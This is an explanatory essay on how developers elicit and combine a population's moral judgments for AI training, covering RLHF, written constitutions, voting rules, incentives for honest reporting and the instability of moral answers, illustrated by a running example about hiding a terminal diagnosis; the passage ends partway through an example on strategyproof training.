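# Eliciting a population's moral judgments for AI training: voting, deliberation, peer prediction and markets

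## How moral judgments reach an AI, and what a reward can favour

Companies train conversational AI systems partly on human judgments about how the systems should behave. Some of these judgments are moral, such as whether an assistant should help someone tell a lie. A developer that wants its system to reflect the moral views of a population, and not only those of its own staff, has to ask that population. It can hold a vote, or bring a random sample of people together to discuss the question before they answer. It can also pay respondents according to how their answers relate to other people's, or let people trade contracts whose value depends on a moral verdict. Each method rewards some answers more than others, through money, influence on the result or the good opinion of other participants, so the answer that benefits a respondent most may differ from what the respondent thinks.

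Public judgments enter training in two ways. People can compare a model's outputs, and a training algorithm learns a score from the comparisons. Or people can agree on written principles, and the developer trains the model to follow them. Both the learned score and the written principles are specifications, meaning the rules or reward that define how an AI system should behave.

### Ratings and comparisons

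Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model trained to predict the next word in a vast body of human writing. The model reproduces whatever that writing contains, including insults and errors. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF as the dominant way to correct this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential account, describes how RLHF turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT.

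About 40 contractors, called annotators, first wrote examples of good replies for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusted the language model so that its replies received higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started from. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular variant, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

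The numbers have a definite meaning. Training fits them so that the difference between two replies' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers one reply to the other:

r(A) − r(B) = ln [ P(A preferred) / P(B preferred) ]

If 60% of annotators prefer reply A, the fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 90% prefer it, the difference is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. In both cases A scores higher and training moves the model towards A. The 40% who preferred B in the first case only make the gap smaller.

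Such disagreement is common. Pairs of InstructGPT annotators gave the same answer on about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues say the model learned the views of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than those of humanity at large. A developer who wanted a population's views could use the same training method and recruit the annotators from that population.

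### Written principles

RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of labels, and nobody can read that many and work out their overall effect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave this as one reason for replacing human labels about harm with roughly ten principles in plain English, which they called a constitution.

Their training had two stages. In the first, the model answered a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, such as a request for help in breaking into a neighbour's wifi. It then critiqued its answer against one of the principles and revised it. The researchers trained the model on the revisions. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and picked the one in each pair that better fitted a given principle. These picks replaced human comparisons in training a reward model, though humans still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.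 The rest of the process was the same as in RLHF. The researchers described their choice of principles as "fairly ad hoc" and wrote that a wider set of stakeholders should choose them again.

Developers now work with much longer documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in continuous prose the values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, usually with reasons. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models use the text to generate training conversations and to rank possible responses. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a target to train models towards and test them against. At both companies, employees decide what the document says. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its draft, and OpenAI treats public feedback as one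 of several inputs to changes that its staff approve.

The public can help draft the principles for an AI. *C3AI* (2025) lists surveys, voting platforms and moral conversations with a language model as ways to gather candidate principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used public votes to train a model in *Collective Constitutional AI*. A sample of 1,002 US adults proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them, choosing to agree, disagree or pass. The team removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275 statements. They sorted the voters into two opinion groups and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.45, well below the cut-off of about 0.72.

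*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles far more easily than the choices of crowdworkers, but cautions that the collective version is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplied score partly answers that objection, because strong dissent in the smaller group can be enough to exclude a statement.

The two routes can also be combined. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate replies to each of a series of prompts on contentious subjects. A separate model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed amendments to the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some of them. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the amendments expressed what they had meant.

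In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask how the judgments people express in RLHF relate to their actual preferences. The question applies equally to votes on principles.

### The running example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant should help a family hide a terminal diagnosis from an elderly parent, for example by wording a harmless explanation for the hospital visits. Each person in the population either approves or disapproves of the assistant helping. In fact 60% approve, but nobody knows this. Everyone starts with the same belief, which economists call a common prior, that the share who approve is either 60% or 90%, with each equally likely.

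Each respondent also knows their own view. That view is evidence about the population, because a respondent is more likely to approve if 90% of the population approves than if 60% does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, determines how much the respondent's own view should change their estimate of the population's.

It is easiest to follow with a head count. Picture 100 people from a population with 90% approval and 100 people from a population with 60% approval, in equal numbers because the two cases are equally likely. Among these 200 people there are 90 + 60 = 150 approvers. Of the 150, 90 come from the high-approval population, which is 60%. Someone who approves should therefore put a probability of 60% on the high figure and 40% on the low one. In the usual notation:

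P(90% | approve) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

The approver's expected level of approval is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 54% + 24% = **78%**.

The same head count contains 10 + 40 = 50 disapprovers, of whom only 10, or 20%, come from the high-approval population:

P(90% | disapprove) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

The disapprover expects 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 18% + 48% = **66%**.

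Both kinds of respondent would have forecast 75% before taking their own view into account. Approving raises the forecast by three points and disapproving lowers it by nine, because disapproval is the rarer view under either figure and so gives more information. The true figure is 60%, so both forecasts are too high. Both kinds of respondent expect a majority to approve, so those who disapprove expect to be in the minority. Real respondents do not calculate like this, and real opinion can take more than two values, but the simplification makes it possible to work out exactly which answer a given method rewards.

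### Sincerity, conformity and anticipation

A respondent has a personal judgment about what is right or permissible, and a prediction of what other respondents will answer. The answer that earns the highest reward, if there is one, may match neither. Respondents can therefore behave in three ways.

*Sincerity* is reporting one's own judgment truthfully. *Conformity* is giving the answer others give instead of one's own, to gain a reward for agreeing or avoid a penalty for disagreeing. *Anticipation* is accurately forecasting others' answers and presenting the result as a forecast.

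Suppose a woman disapproves of hiding the diagnosis. If the developer asks her whether the assistant should help, her sincere answer is no, but her conforming answer is yes, because she expects about two people in three to say yes. If the developer asks what share of people will say yes, her anticipating answer is 66%. A man who approves would say yes whether he was being sincere or conforming, so nobody could tell his motive from his answer. Only people who think they are in the minority have to choose between sincerity and conformity. The developer counts 60% in favour if everyone is sincere, but 100% if everyone conforms to the expected majority, which leaves the disapproval of the other 40% unrecorded.

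The disapprover who writes "66%" is honestly reporting what she expects. This causes trouble only if the developer mistakes her forecast for a moral opinion, and the wording of the question can make that mistake more likely. Coyne contrasts asking whether "most people would find this offensive" with asking whether the system should be able to produce the output at all. An instruction simply to evaluate whether something is offensive could be read either way, and annotators who read it differently will submit a mixture of opinions and forecasts. Whether the developer should want opinions or forecasts depends on the role annotators are supposed to play.

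The answer that brings the most reward can depend on a single employer's opinion. Coyne recounts that the researchers selecting annotators for InstructGPT compared candidates' labels with their own and treated agreement below 75% as a soft ground for rejection. A candidate who needed the work did best to guess what the researchers thought. Respondents can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose a developer averages people's ratings of a practice from 0 to 100, and one respondent thinks the right average is 40 but expects the others to push it to 70. A rating of 0 would lower the average more than an honest 40.

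### Why anyone adds incentives

Most surveys pay a flat fee or nothing, so respondents receive the same amount even if they answer falsely or carelessly. Someone who wants to seem compassionate can claim a compassionate-sounding view, and someone in a hurry can click the first option. Huang and colleagues required participants to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, partly to reduce nonsense entries. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, adds that fatigue over long sessions may also make labels drift away from what annotators actually prefer.

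The obvious way to discourage careless answers to a factual question is to pay for correct ones. The question about the diagnosis has no answer key, so a bonus has to depend on something else, usually other people's answers. The simplest method is to pay respondents for agreeing with others. But a badly chosen bonus can reward the carelessness it was meant to prevent. The Stanford chapter describes work by Hartline and colleagues on students who graded one another's assignments and earned credit for accuracy. Under one scoring rule, a student who gave every assignment 80% could score 96% for accuracy without reading any of them. Similarly, a moral survey that pays for agreement can reward a respondent who always ticks the popular answer without considering the question.

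### Strategyproofness and truthful equilibrium

A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an exact version for annotators who care how the finished model behaves. Take any one annotator and any data at all from the others. The benefit the annotator can expect from the model after labelling honestly must be at least as large as after labelling in line with any false set of preferences. Writing U for that expected benefit:

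U(honest report, others' reports) ≥ U(false report, others' reports), for every false report and every possible set of others' reports

Game theorists then call honesty a dominant strategy. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1, the bidder at 6 wins and pays 4. If the item is worth 6 to her, a bid of 5 would have left the price at 4, and a bid of 3 would have lost her the chance to buy it for 4. If the item is worth 4 to the bidder at 4, he could have won only by bidding above 6, and would then have paid 6 for it. Bidders can therefore bid what the item is worth to them without guessing what the others will bid.

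In a *truthful equilibrium*, honesty is each person's best reply if the others are honest. It need not be the best reply to any other set of reports. Suppose two observers in the same town each report whether it rained and earn a bonus if their reports match. If one reports honestly, the other does best to report honestly too. But if one always writes "dry" without looking, the other does best to write "dry" as well, even when it rains. Always writing "dry" is therefore also an equilibrium, and it earns both observers the bonus every time, even though their reports contain no information about the weather.

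Strategyproofness is a stronger guarantee than a truthful equilibrium because it means that no respondent can gain by lying, whatever the others say. A truthful equilibrium gives the disapprover in the running example that assurance only if she believes the others will answer honestly, and she may well suspect them of saying whatever sounds respectable.

Even so, strategyproofness does not guarantee effort. A flat fee is trivially strategyproof for someone with no stake in the outcome, since they neither gain nor lose by misreporting. To make people take care, a method has to make honesty strictly better for them than the alternatives.

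Making an RLHF method strategyproof can also make the resulting model worse for the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two recent RLHF methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single annotator can, in the worst case, make the model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the outputs that no annotator actually cares about. But they also prove that any fully strategyproof RLHF method with k annotators can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the average benefit of the best possible model. Their own method is approximately strategyproof, which means an annotator can still gain by lying, but only up to a small limit. These theorems show what a calculating annotator could do, but not how many annotators calculate in this way.

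## Whether the answers are votes, evidence or no opinion at all

If a developer learns that 60% of a population approve of an assistant helping to hide a diagnosis, the developer could treat that figure as a vote that settles the matter, as evidence that helping is right, or only as a record of what people believe. Coyne argues that developers rarely make this choice explicit, although it affects whom they should recruit and how they should interpret disagreement.

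### What annotators are there to do

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, *extension*, annotators stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case. They should give the answer the designers would give, and the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. InstructGPT's annotators had this role. The researchers gave them written instructions and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

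Annotators can also supply *evidence*, which gives the designers a reason to believe something. It may be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe or, if there are moral facts, whether hiding the diagnosis is wrong. Or it may be about what a community believes, as in an opinion poll.

Finally, annotators can have *authority*, meaning that their answers bind the designers because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne compares such annotators to a small legislature. A single contractor doesn't have this authority, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their answers.

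The roles call for different procedures:

| Role | Whom to ask | What disagreement means | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to answer as the designers would | Error, which the designers can correct | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Someone is wrong | A single verdict, such as the majority's |
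| Evidence about community beliefs | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | The population is divided | The percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | The people entitled to decide are divided | Majority rule by default, but the choice needs a defence on grounds of fairness |

The woman in the running example who disapproves of hiding the diagnosis would answer differently depending on her role. She should guess what the developer thinks if her role is to extend the developer's judgment. She should report her own judgment if her role is to give evidence about right and wrong, or to exercise authority. If her role is to help the developer learn what the community believes, she could either give her own view as one observation in a sample or forecast that 66% will approve.

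Researchers often check labels by measuring how much annotators agree. High agreement is reassuring if there is one right answer, but a poll or a vote can be sound even when people disagree. A developer who drops dissenting annotators from a representative sample, or pays a bonus for agreement, suppresses the minority views that the sample was meant to capture. Coyne also warns that a company may advertise its annotators as independent while controlling their answers, so that it appears less responsible for harm. Evidence and authority are easier to reconcile. For example, a jury can have a claim to obedience both because its members were chosen at random and because they tend to reach the right verdict.

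Coyne thinks the role of the public's answers should depend on the subject. Designers may choose a chatbot's tone themselves, but in Coyne's view they should consult community standards on offensive lyrics and seek a binding public decision on whether the chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. Coyne holds that answers do not serve as evidence where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question. The question about the diagnosis may be one of these cases. A developer who thinks it has a right answer needs some reason to expect a majority to find it.

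### When a majority is evidence of what is right

The classic reason to treat a majority's answer as evidence is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that one of two answers is correct, that each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

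With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For 101 voters the same calculation adds up every case in which at least 51 are right:

P(majority right) = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ **0.98**

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 58% of the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, because majority voting in a large group amplifies a shared tendency to be wrong just as it does a shared tendency to be right.

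If a developer polls 101 people drawn at random from the population in the running example, a majority will approve of helping about 98% of the time. If helping is right, each person drawn had a 60% chance of being right, and the majority is nearly always right. If helping is wrong, each had a 40% chance, and the majority is nearly always wrong. The developer sees the same votes in both cases, so they cannot tell from the count alone whether helping is right.

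The theorem applies only if there is a fact for voters to be right about. Moral realists believe there are such facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks. Anti-realists who regard moral judgments as expressions of attitude do not, so for them a majority shows only which attitude is more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that constructivists, who reject realism but think people create moral facts through their shared social life, can also use the theorem, provided that the society has constructed the fact before the vote. On one such view, the right answer is whatever the community's prevailing norms recommend. A voter who follows her conscience is then answering a different question, and her forecast of other people's views may be better evidence of the right answer than her own judgment.

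The voters also need *competence*, meaning that they must do better than a coin flip, and a widespread prejudice can push most people below that threshold. Democratic parliaments have reached opposite decisions on euthanasia and same-sex marriage. If the moral facts are the same everywhere, some of those majorities were wrong. A realist can reply that circumstances matter and that, for example, hiding a diagnosis may be worse where patients expect to hear the truth. That explains some of the disagreement, but it does not show that voters are right more often than not. Competence is easier to assume if moral facts are just local norms, since people usually know the norms they live by. Researchers have also proposed replacing the majority's answer with the one that proves more common than respondents predicted, in the hope of correcting majorities that are wrong.

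Independence is the hardest premise to meet. If 101 voters were independent and each 60% reliable, a vote of 61 to 40 would turn even odds into odds of about 5,000 to 1 that the majority was right (1.5 to the power of the winning margin, 21). Hardly anyone would be so sure of a moral conclusion from 101 answers. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they still share a language, news sources and religious traditions, and they all read the same wording of the question.

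Suppose instead that the shared influences are helpful three times out of four, when each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading one time in four, when each is right only 30% of the time. Each voter's average accuracy is still 60%, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. But the majority of a large group is now almost always right in the helpful cases and almost always wrong in the misleading ones, so it is right about 75% of the time however many more people vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general tension. Votes look independent only when all the shared influences are held fixed, but voters do worse than a coin toss when those influences are misleading. A realist would count a shared upbringing as one such source of common error. Someone who equates morality with local norms would see it as part of how people learn the right answer, although a whole community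 can still misjudge what its members think.

Believing the theorem can make votes less independent. A voter who thinks she is right 60% of the time and the majority is right 98% of the time has a good reason to abandon her own view for the one she expects to win. If many voters do this, their votes add little information and the majority loses its advantage.

### Answers without a settled view

Counting votes or weighing evidence assumes that each respondent has a judgment to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check this before they ask how to combine the answers. They draw on a long line of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same policy questions at different times often gave barely related answers. An answer is called a *non-attitude* when the respondent has no opinion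 but replies anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference still partly reflects what the person cares about.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two collections of ratings on scales up to 100. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains scores for how harmful a prompt is. In PRISM, the same person's scores for nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. In 44 of those pairs, both the prompt and the reply were identical. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers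 classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Most of the other five appeared to be mistakes about the task.

Those counts describe only the inconsistent cases, which the researchers classified partly by the content being rated. They treated an inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. Someone with no fixed view of "Hi there!" may still have a firm view about deceiving a parent.

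The PluriHarms test is closer to moral judgment. It compared 100 annotators' scores for differently worded prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. The scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request phrased as maximising power output. That annotator may have lacked technical knowledge, not a moral opinion, and so failed to see that the second request was dangerous.

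The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency therefore did not cancel out as random error would. This does not prove that the filtered verdicts are better, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent whether or not they have thought about it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

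They also accept that many preferences are real, especially where one reply is clearly better than another. As signs of a real preference, they look for answers that stay the same over time and under rewording, fit the person's other attitudes and predict what the person does. A person who picks A over B in only 75% of contexts may still have a weak preference worth learning from. However, consistent answers don't show that annotators are answering the same question. One annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "comforting", and both will pass every repeat test.

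### Moral judgments on re-asking

Several experiments have asked the same people the same moral questions more than once. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023) used six dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others and repeated them after six to eight days. On average, 49% of participants changed their rating on a seven-point scale, but only 14% crossed the midpoint. Such dilemmas are designed to be unusually hard, but an earlier project, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), found that answers to two standard moral questionnaires were about as stable. Rehren also could not easily explain the changes as the result of people reconsidering in the light of reasons.

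In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a question closer to the ones developers ask. Participants saw the same pairs, mixed in with many others, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, 82 people made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the patient, and about 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. In one divided pair, one patient would gain 25 years of life, while the other would gain 20 but had waited longer and would be able to work more.

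These figures are far from what random choice would produce. Each pair could appear 20 times, and someone who tossed a coin every time would make their more frequent choice about 59% of the time on average. Accidental choices explain little of the inconsistency, since participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. Most participants leaned toward one option, but in contested cases they did not always choose it.

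A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. Its 404 participants changed their answers to repeated kidney cases 6% to 20% of the time over three to five sessions, and did so more often when a case involved more trade-offs. Some came to rely more on the one feature they thought most important. They may have worked out what they believed, or they may have been tired and stopped reading the other features. A developer would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

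The form of the question matters too. In six studies with 719 participants in total, *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found that people's view of which of two acts was more moral could reverse depending on how they were asked, even when the methods should logically have given the same result. A developer who switches from ratings to comparisons may therefore get a different moral ranking even if people's values have not changed.

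### Undecided respondents

Most comparison tasks make people choose one of the options. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people don't have to. They gave two groups 15 choices about which patient should receive a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also ask for a coin flip. The second group asked for a coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers (30%).

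Neither discarding the requests for a coin flip nor splitting them equally between the two patients reproduced the forced choices. The group that had to choose gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that could ask for a coin flip, that share was 89% with the flips discarded and 77% with them split. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin-flip answers would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice, so the undecided respondents still leaned one way on average.

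People can be undecided for different reasons. Someone choosing between two patients may find them equally deserving, may think each has a strong claim of a different kind, or may not want to decide who lives. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) reports signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of 20 interviewees. It distinguishes indifference, which leaves a developer free to choose either option, from conflict, which marks a morally difficult case. A forced choice records both as an ordinary preference.

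Language models may widen the gap. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave several models from 2024 and 2025 the option of a coin flip, and they chose it far less often than people did. Training smaller models on a few thousand human decisions made them express more indecision, but mostly on cases where the human respondents had made a choice.

### What an incentive for honesty can do

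When a respondent has no judgment and the form offers only "yes" and "no", an incentive for honesty cannot make the answer more honest, because neither option would be a sincere answer or a lie.

Suppose a fifth of the population has no view about hiding the diagnosis, and the rest split 60 to 40 in favour. Approvers then make up 48% of the population. If those without a view answer at random, the developer will count 58% in favour. If they all say yes because it sounds kinder, the count will be 68%. A rule that made everyone else answer honestly would not remove this difference.

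A bonus may still persuade someone who would have clicked at random to stop and think, and she may find that she does have a view. If the form has an "undecided" box and ticking it doesn't reduce her bonus, she can also report truthfully that she has none. But the wording and examples she sees will partly shape any view she forms, and she may honestly give different answers on Monday and Friday. Paying for honesty can't settle which answer the developer should use.

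She can also make an honest forecast. Because she has no view of her own to learn from, she would keep the starting estimate that 75% of people approve. If the bonus rewards agreement with others, that forecast gives her enough reason to answer yes, and the developer will record her as approving when she has no opinion. Asking her again next week would not reveal the error, because she would expect the same majority and give the same answer.

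## Voting rules and the temptation to misreport

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, meaning that nobody has a reason to lie about which result they want. Suppose 101 people vote on whether the assistant should help the family hide the diagnosis, and one of them is the woman who disapproves. If the other 100 split 50 to 50, her vote decides the result, so voting no gets her what she wants. If they split any other way, her vote doesn't change the result. Voting no is therefore never worse for her than voting yes, even if she is sure that most people will approve.

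This guarantee covers only the effect of her vote on the result. She may still have a reason to misreport if colleagues can see her ballot or if she likes to be on the winning side. She also has little reason to think hard, because her vote is unlikely to decide the result. If 60% of the population approves, the chance that 100 other voters split evenly is about 1%, and if 90% approves, it is almost zero. She puts a probability of 80% on the 60% figure, so she rates her chance of deciding the vote at about 0.8%. The man who approves puts only 40% on it and rates his chance at about 0.4%.

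### Three or more options

Suppose the developer asks voters to rank three possible replies instead of answering yes or no. The assistant could *write* the false explanation, suggest ways to *avoid* the subject without saying anything untrue, or *decline* to help. A voter can now misreport without backing the reply she likes least, by ranking a compromise above her favourite or putting a strong rival last.

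Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that no reasonable rule removes this temptation. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that take a ranking of the options from each voter and return one winner. It has three conditions:

- voters may submit any ranking they like
- at least three options can win, given suitable rankings
- chance plays no part in choosing the winner

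Under these conditions, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's top choice always wins. Every other rule has some set of ballots at which a voter gains by misreporting. The theorem doesn't establish how often such ballots occur. Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't remove the problem, because a more general theorem of Gibbard's also covers scores.

The Borda count can tempt voters to misreport. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last, and the option with the most points wins. Suppose five voters are split as in the running example, so that three approve of helping and rank the replies write, avoid, decline, while two disapprove and rank them decline, avoid, write. The developer has announced that ties go to the more cautious reply.

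| Ballots | Write | Avoid | Decline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is sincere | 6 | 5 | 4 | Write |
| One disapprover moves "avoid" to first place | 6 | 6 | 3 | Avoid |
| The three approvers also move "avoid" to last place | 6 | 3 | 6 | Decline |

In the second row, a disapprover has given up on her favourite and secured her second choice instead of her last. The approvers can respond by ranking "avoid" last. If only one of them does, "write" wins again, but if all three do without consulting one another, the reply they all like least wins. Each voter's best ballot depends on how the others vote, so she has to predict their ballots to choose her own well. The developer reads the ballots as moral opinions and may conclude that someone who objects to any help would prefer the assistant to give some.

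### Views on a single scale

The theorem may not hold when people are unlikely to have some of the possible rankings. Suppose the developer asks how strict the assistant should be about family deceptions, from 0 (always help) to 100 (always refuse), and five people want 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90. Someone whose ideal is 50 would presumably rather have 60 than 90. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has one ideal point and likes a result less the further it is from that point in either direction.

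If the developer takes the mean, the result is 52. The person who wants 90 can raise it to 54 by reporting 100. The others can exaggerate too. If the two most lenient people report 0 and the two strictest report 100, the remaining person can keep the mean at 50 by reporting 50, and nobody can then get a result they prefer by changing only their own report. The mean is moderate even though four of the five reports are false.

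If the developer takes the median (the middle report), the result is 50, and it stays at 50 even if the strictest person reports 100. That person can move the median only by reporting something below 50, which would move it in the wrong direction. The same is true of everyone else above the middle, and the reverse is true of everyone below it. The person in the middle already has the result they want. The median is therefore strategyproof for single-peaked preferences.

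The median rule discourages misreporting by ignoring how far each person is from the middle. The result would be the same whether the strictest person wanted 51 or 100. Some moral views also have more than one peak. Someone might think the assistant should either help the family properly or refuse outright, and that half-hearted help is the worst option. That person could gain by misreporting even under the median rule.

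### How RLHF combines disagreement

Standard RLHF has no explicit voting rule, but it has to combine annotators' comparisons into one score per reply. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which voting rule this amounts to. They study *hidden context*, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. This most obviously includes the annotator's identity, but also their mood and the instructions they were following.

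With two replies, the difference in score equals the logarithm of the odds, as in the formula for RLHF given earlier. With three or more replies and annotators who disagree, no single set of scores may match all the odds at once, so training settles on a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the compromise ranks replies by their average win rate:

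Borda score of reply A = average, over every other reply B, of P(A preferred to B)

This is the Borda count in another form. In the sincere case above, "write" beats each of the other replies with 60% of the voters, so its average is 60%. "Avoid" gets 40% against "write" and 60% against "decline", so it averages 50%, and "decline" averages 40%. Dividing the table's 6, 5 and 4 points by ten gives the same averages. A disapprover can also manipulate the result in the same way, by labeling "avoid" as better than "decline", which raises the average for "avoid" to 60%.

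The choice of replies to compare can change the winner even if everyone is honest. Suppose annotators compare "write" with two versions of "decline", and everybody slightly prefers the first version to the second. "Write" wins 60% against each version. The first "decline" wins 40% against "write" and 100% against its near-copy, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer "write". Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-copies may be common among chatbot replies.

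Siththaranjan and colleagues also give an example in which everyone answers honestly but following the majority lowers the average benefit. A company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, which they find a nuisance, while the other 20% each gain 10 units. Showing it gives an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per user, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so training removes it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which reply a person prefers but not how strongly. They add that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous if the people with the strongest feelings are extremists.

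They tested the effect of hidden context on a public data set in which some annotators had judged replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time. One trained on both sets of labels did so 25.1% of the time. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each reply and to favour replies whose low-end scores were still good. This cut the rate to 13.4% but lowered accuracy in judging helpfulness by two percentage points. The experiment had no strategic annotators. The claim that annotators have an incentive to misreport rests on earlier work in social choice theory on the Borda count.

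The match with the Borda count depends on how the developer collects the data. Stanford's textbook chapter notes that annotation projects may show some kinds of reply more often than others, which changes the implicit voting rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that when a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF respects majority preferences between pairs, and so ranks first any reply that beats each of the others by a majority.

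### Making training strategyproof

Kleine Buening and colleagues study what happens when annotators try to steer the finished model. In their setup, each of k annotators puts a weight on each feature of a reply, such as honesty or gentleness, and their benefit from a reply is the weighted sum of its features. The developer gives each annotator a fixed set of n pairs of replies to compare. An honest annotator chooses between two replies with odds that depend on the difference in benefit, so someone with larger weights chooses more consistently. A strategic annotator labels as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model that gives annotators the highest average benefit.

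A simplified case shows how one annotator can ruin the model by exaggerating about an irrelevant feature. There are ten annotators and two replies, one candid (+1 for honesty) and the other deceptive (−1 for honesty) but with footnotes (+1 for footnotes). Nine annotators give honesty a weight of 1, the tenth gives it −1, and none of them cares about footnotes. If the developer estimates each person's weights and averages them, honesty gets 0.8 and footnotes get 0, so the candid reply scores 0.8 and the deceptive one −0.8.

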